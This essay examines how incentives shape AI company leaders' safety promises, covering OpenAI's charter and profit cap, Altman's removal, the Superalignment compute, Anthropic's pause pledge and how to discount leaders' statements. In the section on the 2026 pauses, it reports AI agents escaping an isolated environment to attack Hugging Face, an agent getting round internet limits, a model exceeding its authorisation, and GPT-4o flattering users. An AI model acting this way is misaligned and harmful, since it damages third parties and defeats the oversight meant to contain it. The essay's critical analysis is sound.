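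A race can therefore favour the least worried developer and make the others act as though they were less worried than they are. An observer who saw only the realistic team's choice might wrongly conclude that its leader underestimated the danger.

### How much personal incentives explain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they say that explaining developers' behaviour by personal incentives is "somewhat overdoing things". They accept that some people at AI companies call a race inevitable and decide to profit from it, but they don't think this is the main reason for most companies' behaviour.

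They put more weight on ordinary delusion. Engineers have often hurt themselves with inventions they thought were safe enough. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. People also get used to danger. In the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients who received it. The rate then stayed more than a hundred times higher than today's for over two decades, perhaps because it already looked low for surgery. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while some AI executives calmly put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%.

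Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives who talk about extinction don't believe in it the way they believe that a road is dangerous to cross. This is hard to test, because someone who speaks calmly about a disaster may not have taken it in, but people who have can also speak calmly, as surgeons do about death.

Their last explanation is selection. They say the people who truly understood the threat didn't start AI companies. The claim is hard to refute in this form, because they would probably take a founder's optimism as proof that he had not understood. It is plausible that less worried people were more likely to become founders, and this weaker claim fits the unilateralist's curse.

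These explanations count against the cynical account that developers continue for the money even though they know the work will probably kill everyone. They do less to rule out the possibility that incentives shape what developers sincerely believe. Valier's death suggests that he believed in his rockets, but fame and admiring audiences may have contributed to that belief.

### "It will be built anyway, so better by us"

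People who fear AI can still give a respectable reason for building it. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had held back from AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". If AI will be built anyway, the world may be better off with a careful developer in the lead.

The argument has four premises. Someone will build the technology whether or not this company does. This company would be safer than whoever took its place. Its entry won't make its rivals much faster or more reckless. And it will stop if the danger becomes too great.

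Small changes in these premises can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that if the company stays out, a rival will certainly build a powerful AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the company enters, it has a 25% chance of building the AI instead, and its version would carry a 15% risk. Entering reduces the overall risk from 20% to 18.75%. But if there was only a 90% chance that anyone would build it without the company, the risk of staying out is 18%, so entering is slightly worse. Entering is also worse if the extra competition raises everyone's risk by a tenth, which brings the total to 20.6%. This calculation covers only the danger, and a company that expects large benefits from AI could accept some extra risk for them.

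**Someone will build it anyway.** The best defence of this premise is that several rich companies in more than one country are already building frontier AI, and none can stop the rest by leaving. Scientists also tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he correctly assumed that others were close behind him. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he meant to keep quiet, but when war came he told other scientists because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

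Leaders have a reason to like this premise, since it makes them feel less responsible for the result. It can also be self-fulfilling. If five developers each continue only because they expect the other four to, the technology arrives because they all believe it is inevitable. Scientists have sometimes avoided this outcome. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the pause held until they agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

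Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers now justify building AI by saying that China would otherwise build it first, a reason people didn't give when OpenAI began. They argue that someone who thought it would be terrible for either side to build AI would at least suggest a treaty. The argument about China could be correct even though it came later, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since called for outside governance of AI, which answers part of the criticism.

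**We would be safer than our replacement.** Companies can differ in how much they test their models, what they refuse to release and whom they hire. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable systems, attract researchers who care about safety and show rivals that precautions are affordable. It might also have more influence on new laws than a company that stopped competing.

But Van den Steen's theory predicts that nearly every developer will think its own approach is the best, even without vanity. The founder's pride and her need to recruit people push her towards the same conclusion. She may also compare her company with its most reckless rival. A typical rival is the fairer comparison, because her staff and customers would scatter among all the others if her company closed. Her belief would be more convincing if outsiders who knew the companies' practices, but not their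 names, ranked hers as the safest.

A company might argue that it won't speed up the others. It could try to stay just behind the leaders, publish its safety research and keep its other discoveries secret. If rivals would have made the same advances a few months later, it may have little effect on the pace of development. In the race model, adding another team can even reduce the risk in some cases.

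In most cases, adding a team makes disaster more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 4, e = 1 and every team's capability known to all, going from four teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 39% to 45%. They recommend that teams merge, which suggests that a worried researcher might do more good by joining an existing company than by founding a new one. A new company can also attract investment to the whole field and show rivals what is possible. Founders have little reason to look hard for such effects, because their company gets credit for its own achievements but isn't held responsible for speeding up its rivals.

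**We will stop if it becomes too dangerous.** This promise is easy to make when stopping seems a long way off, and it helps a company recruit worried people. By the time the company has to stop, it may have far more revenue to lose and many more staff and shareholders to disappoint. A defender can reply that a company outside the field has no development to pause, while a leading company that paused could show others the danger was real. Accepting a short delay shows that a company can give up some speed, but it doesn't show that the company would stop competing.

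The other premises also weaken this one. Suppose new evidence doubles the estimated risk, to 30% for the company's own AI and 40% for a rival's. If the company stopped, the more dangerous rival would still take its place, so the reasoning that justified entering also justifies continuing. That would remain true however high both risks rose, as long as the company's own stayed lower. A company could avoid this by promising to stop if its main rivals also stop, in a way that each can verify. It could also name a level of risk at which it will stop whatever they do, but it would then have to accept that a less careful company might finish the work.

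## What the leaders of AI companies said and did as their position changed

Several AI companies promised years ago to stop, share or slow down if AI became too dangerous, and enough time has passed to compare those promises with what the companies did. Dated documents can show whether a leader's views changed before or after his position did, but they seldom show why. A leader who breaks a promise may have learned something new, or he may never have meant it. He may also have sincerely come to believe that the promise no longer made sense, just when keeping it went against his interests.

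### OpenAI's founding aims

In February 2015, when Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. Musk's lawsuit later made the email public. Altman had no AI company at the time, so running one can't be why he believed someone would build AI anyway. The email is better evidence than Amodei's recollection of his own early views, because Altman wrote it before he co-founded OpenAI.

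OpenAI (2015) announced itself that December as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which would leave it free to concentrate on doing good. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named Altman and Musk among the backers. The announcement has since been edited. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied the original text, which says that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's page now omits "safely". OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the edit, which may only have been meant to fix a clumsy phrase.

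In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company to raise money, saying it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the non-profit.

New evidence explains this change well. Researchers had found that larger models trained on more computing power worked much better, and donations on the scale of Musk's $38 million couldn't pay for them. But the cost mattered only because OpenAI had decided to stay at the frontier. OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it had to, because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. Anyone who wanted to build the most advanced AI would have found that easy to accept.

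### The promise to help a rival

The Charter also contained an unusual promise that directly addressed the danger of a race. If a careful project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work), OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

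Amodei led safety work at OpenAI at the time. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, his private notes show that this clause was his most important safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had gained the right to veto any such merger.

Four years later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the clause and the profit cap as ways to keep the company's own incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI explained that the cap removed the temptation to chase unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophic. The company had therefore seen how money could distort its decisions and described the problem clearly. But if Amodei's notes are right, an investor could already block one of the two protections. Leaving that out looks strategic, although whoever wrote the text may not have known about the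 veto or thought it a formality.

In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, and dropped its cap on what investors could earn. Altman wrote in May that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is a poor argument. If many companies share the market, investors are unlikely to reach the cap, so it does no harm, and if OpenAI wins outright, the original reason for it still applies. Money is a simpler explanation, since a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could have shrunk by half if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

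OpenAI's new statement of principles, published in April 2026, leaves out the promise to help a rival (Euronews, 2026). The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it isn't clear whether the company still considers itself bound by it. The promise was always easy to escape, because OpenAI would have judged whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and a leader who wanted to keep competing could sincerely have concluded that no rival was.

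### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board cited a lack of candour, an explanation that Mollman (2023) called somewhat cryptic in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article in *The Atlantic*, later reported that the directors had found Altman had not been open with them about a range of issues, including a breach of the rules of the board that reviewed new models for safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors, had told three colleagues that Altman shouldn't be the one with a finger on the button for AGI.

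More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in Altman's removal. Many staff would soon be able to sell their shares at a high price, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back. They also had good reason to be angry, because the board had removed a popular leader and barely explained why.

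The directors had the formal right to dismiss Altman, but the company depended on its staff and on Microsoft, and both supported him. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. OpenAI said in March 2024 that a law firm had investigated and found that his conduct did not require his removal. Tech Brew reports that the investigation never produced a written report, and that Altman's allies now fill the board. Whether or not Altman was candid, a leader who has survived a challenge like this has fewer people left who can tell him he is wrong.

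### Computing power promised for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to that amount. Senior managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

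The promise was vaguer than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could give the team 1% in the first year and still be keeping its promise. The promise also covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team got 5% of that amount each year while the company's total doubled annually, its share of the total would fall to 2.5% in the second year, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth.

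Disbanding the team after ten months removed most of the ambiguity, because OpenAI could no longer give it the computing power on any schedule. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by giving the same resources to other safety researchers, but Altman and Brockman didn't claim this in their public reply to Leike. They argued for rigorous testing of models under development and said that empirical understanding could guide the way forward. Kahn took this as a move away from theoretical work on future systems. People who care equally about safety could disagree about whether to make that move.

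OpenAI may have been deceptive, but a purely cynical company would probably have promised less, because breaking the promise brought so much bad publicity. Altman may instead have meant it in July 2023 and then made a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable. OpenAI reviewed its allocation of chips every quarter. In any quarter, a product with millions of waiting users could seem more urgent than research on a future danger, so OpenAI could break the promise without anyone deciding to.

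The timing of the refusals could help distinguish these explanations, but Kahn's sources disagreed about it. Five said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost the influence Sutskever had given it. One said the problem had existed from the start. A shift in power inside the company explains much of what happened if the five are right, but if the problem was there from the start, OpenAI may never have planned to provide the chips.

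### What Musk's lawsuit revealed

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of exploiting a charity to make themselves rich. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that a jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. Because the claims were rejected as too late, the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding aims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk promised to appeal.

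The private messages that the dispute made public are more useful than the dispute itself. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing research was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI's leaders therefore expected its later secrecy before they became powerful, and Musk agreed to it.

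Willison reproduces an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022. Altman wanted to beat rivals to releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The public would have seen the release as generous. The passage doesn't mention safety, although OpenAI could have argued that fewer competitors would make the race safer, which is usually true in the race model.

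At the trial, Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with testimony from former colleagues. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, had described him as saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. A claim that changes with the audience is one sign of a strategic statement. When asked whether he was honest, Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to "yes". Murati, Sutskever and Amodei all later founded companies that compete with OpenAI, so each has a reason to think badly of him. But Amodei took his notes while he still worked at OpenAI, before he had a rival company to promote.

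### Altman's replies to the *New Yorker*

The *New Yorker*'s investigation, published on 6 April 2026, drew on memos that Sutskever had compiled and more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of this material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". One of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of Altman's habits, with "Lying" as the first item.

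Altman gave the magazine two quite different explanations. He said that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, which amounts to saying that his values differ from his critics'. He also said that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but that AI changes extremely quickly (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*). In this second explanation, he attributes his changes of course to new evidence.

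New evidence explains some of these changes in position. In February 2019 OpenAI said that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. It published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions, and it later offered free access to far more capable models. The feared flood of convincing fake text from GPT-2 never came. If OpenAI changed its mind because of this evidence, it acted sensibly.

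New evidence should sometimes favour more caution and sometimes less. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI had given up its non-profit structure, the profit cap, the promise to help a rival, the Superalignment team and its early caution about releases. Each change gave the company more freedom to grow. If new evidence were equally likely to point either way, all five changes would favour growth only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). That figure is too low, because the changes weren't independent. Once OpenAI had decided to raise billions of dollars, several of them were likely to follow.

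Altman gave a third explanation on his blog on 10 April, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the New Yorker article "incendiary", apologised to people he had hurt, and said his aversion to conflict had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the post at length. Aversion to conflict could explain what Murati described, even if Altman never planned to deceive anyone. A leader who hates arguments may agree with whoever he is talking to, and two people who later compare what he told them will both think he lied. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* is less charitable, and says Altman excels at reassuring people that he is on their side.

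In the same post, Altman described how he thinks power distorts judgement. He compared the ambition to be "the one to control AGI" to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels, and said that it "makes people do crazy things" (quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*). He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. That may be right, but OpenAI's business is also to sell AI to as many people as possible.

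### Musk, from warning to building

By 2014 Musk had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, but he didn't yet run one. That October he called AI probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence and compared developing it to summoning a demon. He helped found OpenAI the next year and left its board in 2018. According to Altman, the other founders had refused to give him the sole control he wanted. Musk signed an open letter, published on 22 March 2023, that called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for at least six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

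Nevada state records show that xAI was incorporated on 9 March, almost two weeks before the letter appeared. That timing counts against the explanation that Musk saw nobody pause and then concluded he could do more good by competing, although he might have guessed in advance that the letter would fail.

The letter may have been strategic, because a six-month pause would have helped a newcomer catch up. But that can't explain the warnings of 2014, and many of the researchers who signed had nothing to gain. Musk may have believed throughout that AI is dangerous in other people's hands. He said xAI would be safer because it would build a curious, truth-seeking AI that would therefore find humanity interesting. This fits Van den Steen's prediction that nearly every developer will prefer its own approach. Musk may still have been as worried as he was in 2014, but have come to think that he was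 the exception.

His lawsuit is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI called it an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and xAI would have gained if he had won. Yet he asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's non-profit instead of him, and people with no company to promote have made some of the same complaints.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, because they no longer trusted OpenAI to put safety first. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude and chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) said that the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had begun to release Claude only once the gap between Claude and publicly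 available models had narrowed.

A year later Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude 3 Opus, outperformed its rivals on most of the common tests. By then the company was competing with OpenAI for customers and investors.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set stricter safety standards for more capable models. If the company couldn't meet the standard for its next model, it would have to pause training until it could. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

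On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that dropped the pledge, so it would no longer pause on its own when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular reports on risk. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

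The argument is reasonable but not new. It was already clear in 2023 that rivals might continue while Anthropic paused, and Anthropic still made the pledge, with an exception only for emergencies. The 2026 version makes an exception for ordinary competition. A company in a close race hardly ever has a significant lead, so it would rarely have to pause when a pause is most needed.

Anthropic had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, but by 2026 they had mostly not adopted anything as strict. That is a real reason to reconsider a unilateral pledge. But investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion that same month, so keeping the pledge had also become much more expensive. The two changes came together, and nothing the company has published shows which mattered more. It would help to know whether anyone at Anthropic had written in 2023 that the pledge depended on others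 following, because a condition written down in advance is much more convincing than one added after the pledge became expensive to keep.

In the same week, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is hard to explain by a wish for growth. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with every military contractor. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours.

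### How safety research made AI more capable

Researchers with no power over a company's strategy also make decisions that suit their careers. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that people who set out to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more capable. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he saw much of this himself.

Ngo blames arguments in which a researcher admits that her work might speed up AI but says that it will do more good than harm compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can check this claim, so she can nearly always find a plausible story in which the job she wants is also the right thing to do. Other researchers could have challenged such stories, but in Ngo's account they were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and too ready to assume good intentions.

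Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Safety researchers developed it as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. It also made language models far more useful. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. WebGPT, which could look things up online, began partly as an honesty project, on the theory that a model that can check facts will make things up less often. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into the field.

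Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on human feedback, doubts that it mattered so much. He thinks training a model on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo replies by citing the comparison between the small model and the large one. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the small model had been trained to please the same kind of people who judged it.

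Ngo also describes how Altman used a safety argument for moving fast. An *overhang* is unused potential, such as a large stock of chips that would suddenly make AI much more capable if someone found a better way to use them. Altman argued in 2022 or 2023 that developing AI quickly would use up the overhang and make later progress less abrupt. Ngo then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The plan doesn't completely contradict the argument, since chips that developers use immediately don't create an overhang. But the argument depended on progress slowing down once the existing chips were in use, and more factories would keep progress going.

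Different safety advocates have found reasons to speed up investment, algorithm development and visas for AI researchers, each assuming something else would limit progress. Ngo points out that if people speed up every input, nothing is left to slow AI down.

Ngo is more self-critical than most critics. He says he joined OpenAI largely for the prestige, and while writing he discovered that he had once downvoted a post criticising his community's silence, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. But much of his evidence comes from memory, and he infers people's motives from a pattern of convenient decisions. After seeing further evidence, he retracted his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He also now promotes a different kind of research, which would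 look better if the old kind had failed.

One reader's reply to the essay suggests that selection is part of the explanation. In early 2023 his research group realized that language models would do better with space to write out their thoughts. The group kept quiet to avoid speeding up AI, and worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He also notes that people listened to Kokotajlo's warnings partly because he had worked at OpenAI. A more cautious Kokotajlo would never have joined, and few people would have heard of him. If restraint keeps people from being noticed, those who remain influential will mostly be people who found a reason to go ahead.

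### Does safety give way whenever it becomes expensive?

Some critics go further than Ngo. They argue that a frontier company's concern for safety is real but shallow, and that its account of itself changes to fit whatever helps it grow. In their view, staff sincerely want to do good, and the company pays for safety research as long as it is cheap. When safety and growth seriously conflict, the company chooses growth, its people find a responsible-sounding reason, and those who can't accept the reason leave.

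The Superalignment team and the changes in OpenAI's staff both fit this description. Early employees often came from AI research or the safety community, while by May 2024 newer ones often came from product, sales and marketing, according to Fortune (2024). That August, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left after Sutskever and Leike. Some of them might have left anyway, since turnover is high across the industry.

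People inside these companies can reply that safety and growth conflict less often than the critics think. A company will give a safety team 5% of its chips much more readily than it will delay a release, so the team can do valuable work as long as it doesn't hold up the schedule. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it also means that the best evidence of how much a company cares about safety is whether it delays releases.

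The theory can also become impossible to refute, if a company that carries on is called greedy and a company that pauses is said to be only protecting its reputation. At least one critic avoided this by naming a test while Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense was still undecided: he would think better of Anthropic if it lost the partnership at great cost and remained a frontier company. Anthropic lost most of its government business for a time, and it went public that November as one of the leading developers. This is the clearest evidence against the critics' theory, but it is a single case, and the refusal won the company many admirers.

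### The pauses of 2026

From August 2026 the companies began to slow down in ways that they had avoided for years.

| When | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | OpenAI had discovered in July that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations |
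| September | Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down | A summer of break-ins at several companies |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access during training |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do |
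| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic said that it needed to improve security and alignment |

Most of these steps followed an embarrassing failure, so we can learn less from them about the leaders who took them. To use invented numbers, suppose a leader who cares about safety would pause after a public accident 95% of the time, and a leader who cares only about the business would do so 80% of the time, to calm customers and regulators. A pause is then only about 1.2 times as likely from the first leader as from the second. If there had been no accident, the first might pause 40% of the time and the second 5%, which would make a pause eight times as likely from the leader who cares about safety. For the same reason, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022, before anything had gone wrong, is stronger evidence about its leaders' motives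 than its pause in August 2026.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than its other steps that its leaders cared about more than the business. The company found the problem in its own tests, before the public had used the model, and had already paid for much of the training. In 2025 it had released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users despite some testers' doubts. But by September OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and another accident could have been ruinous, so a leader who cared only about the business might also have shelved the model.

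Responding to an accident is still better than ignoring it. After the break-ins, OpenAI slowed down somewhat and published a detailed account of what its agents had done. Amodei went further in September and asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers and cooperation between governments. These leaders' beliefs had not become completely detached from the evidence, or they would have explained the break-ins away.

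The Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI had been wrong to believe its agents could not get out of an environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI had run about 1,200 AI agents in that environment, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It tightened its controls, but in September another agent got past them.

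This overconfidence may have been an honest error, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar failures in 2026. But all four companies wanted to test their models quickly and cheaply, so they could also have shared a convenient belief. Comparing them with testers who had no product to launch would help to separate these explanations. A run of earlier tests without an escape may also have misled them.

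Amodei's call for a slower pace is consistent with Anthropic's decision seven months earlier to drop its pledge, since in both he assumes that slowing down works only if others do it too. A sincere leader could hold this view, and so could one who wanted credit for caution without having to stop. The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November fits the second explanation less well, because it didn't depend on what rivals did. But the delay was only six weeks, and Altman called for limits on superintelligence the same day, so Anthropic may not have expected to fall far behind. If the six weeks began with the announcement, they end on 11 January 2027. Extending the delay while rivals pulled ahead would be much stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the initial six weeks.

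## How much to discount what a leader says

Outsiders seldom see a leader's private notes, and leaders rarely make decisions that require sacrifice, such as a voluntary pause. So outsiders usually have only a leader's public statements and a rough idea of what she stands to gain from them.

Suppose a chief executive owns billions of dollars of her company's shares and says that its new model is safe. Her shares may explain why she trusts the model, but the finished model would behave the same way if she sold them. Concluding that the model is unsafe because she owns shares would be the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of treating a belief as false because of where it came from. It would also be a mistake to ignore the shares, and philosophers have tried to explain why.

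### Beliefs with an irrelevant cause

An *irrelevant influence* is something that affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. His choice of school seemed to have decided his view of the distinction, even though the choice had nothing to do with it.

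White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that such influences matter in themselves. On his account, Cohen should worry only because equally able people disagree with him, or would if asked.

Vavova replies with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and conclude that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video pushed half of the participants towards one reading of the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reason that pet therapy works, so the cues must not have affected you, because that assumes the belief you're trying to check. To use invented numbers, if unaffected people are right 90% of the time and affected people are right 50% of the time, your confidence should fall from 90% to 70%, even if nobody disagrees with you.

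Vavova's general rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief or on the arguments for it. A chief executive who suspects that money has affected her view of a model therefore can't check this by rereading her own safety report. She could look at her record on similar questions, or at the experiments in which a randomly assigned stake changed what people believed. The mere possibility of bias isn't enough reason to revise a belief, since anyone might be biased about anything.

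Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* applies this reasoning to beliefs that suit the believer. In one example, a billionaire sincerely concludes, on respectable arguments, that income tax is theft. If his wishes played no part, unbiased reasoning happened to lead him to the view he would have wanted. Coincidences like this are easy to accept only if there are few of them.

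Worsnip uses the same point against White. Whenever people disagree, at least some of them are mistaken, but if their opinions follow their interests instead of differing at random, there is also reason to suspect that people on both sides reasoned from what they wanted. Many irrelevant causes of belief are harmless, though. White would not know that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, but studying philosophy gives nobody a motive to get the year wrong.

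Some philosophers say that a person should check whether the evidence supports her belief. Worsnip thinks this is poor advice for someone who may be biased, because she will check the evidence with the same judgement that may be biased. Outsiders are in a better position if they can see the evidence. When a company publishes a test that other people can repeat, its motives matter much less. Motives matter most when a leader describes a model that nobody else has used. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big AI companies work with new models for weeks before the public sees them.

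### Working out the discount

A statement is good evidence if the leader would be much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. The leader whose company built it benefits from calling it safe, and suppose she would do so 90% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. Out of 100 safe models and 100 dangerous ones, she would call 90 of the safe ones and 60 of the dangerous ones safe. Only 90 of those 150 models are safe, so her assurance should raise the outsider's estimate that the model is safe from 50% to just 60%.

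She would warn about the other 50 models, of which 40 are dangerous. Her warning should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of danger from 50% to 80%. Her motive pushes her towards reassurance in both cases, so the outsider should take her warnings more seriously than her reassurances.

Her warnings are weaker evidence if she benefits from them too. They might attract investors, or help to bring in rules that hurt her rivals more than her. Suppose she now gives a warning in a third of the cases where she would have said "safe". She would then warn about 60 of the dangerous models and 40 of the safe ones, so a warning would raise our estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous to only 60%.

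| Leader | Warns when the model is dangerous | Warns when it is safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of safety after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has little to gain either way | 80% | 10% | 89% | 82% |
| Gains by reassuring people | 40% | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Gains by reassuring and by warning | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Ignores the facts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows what is wrong with the genetic fallacy. A leader who says "safe" regardless of the facts gives no evidence either way, so the outsider should stay at 50%. Her saying "safe" would be evidence of danger only if she said it more often about dangerous models than about safe ones.

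The outsider's starting point matters too. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous should move to 31% after a warning from the leader in the second row, but only to 14% after one from the leader in the third. If a leader gives the same warning in ten interviews, the last nine add very little evidence, because the same beliefs and motives produced all ten.

### Do warnings pay?

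Critics who call the warnings marketing disagree about the intended audience, which some say is investors. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accuses Anthropic and other developers of "doom trolling". He imagines Ford reporting that its trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. In his view, a company that believes its own warnings must stop at once, and one that doesn't believe them is frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders. But Ford could end the danger by recalling its trucks, whereas an AI company that stopped would leave its rivals' models in use. A leader may sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that stopping alone would not help, though that position has weak points.

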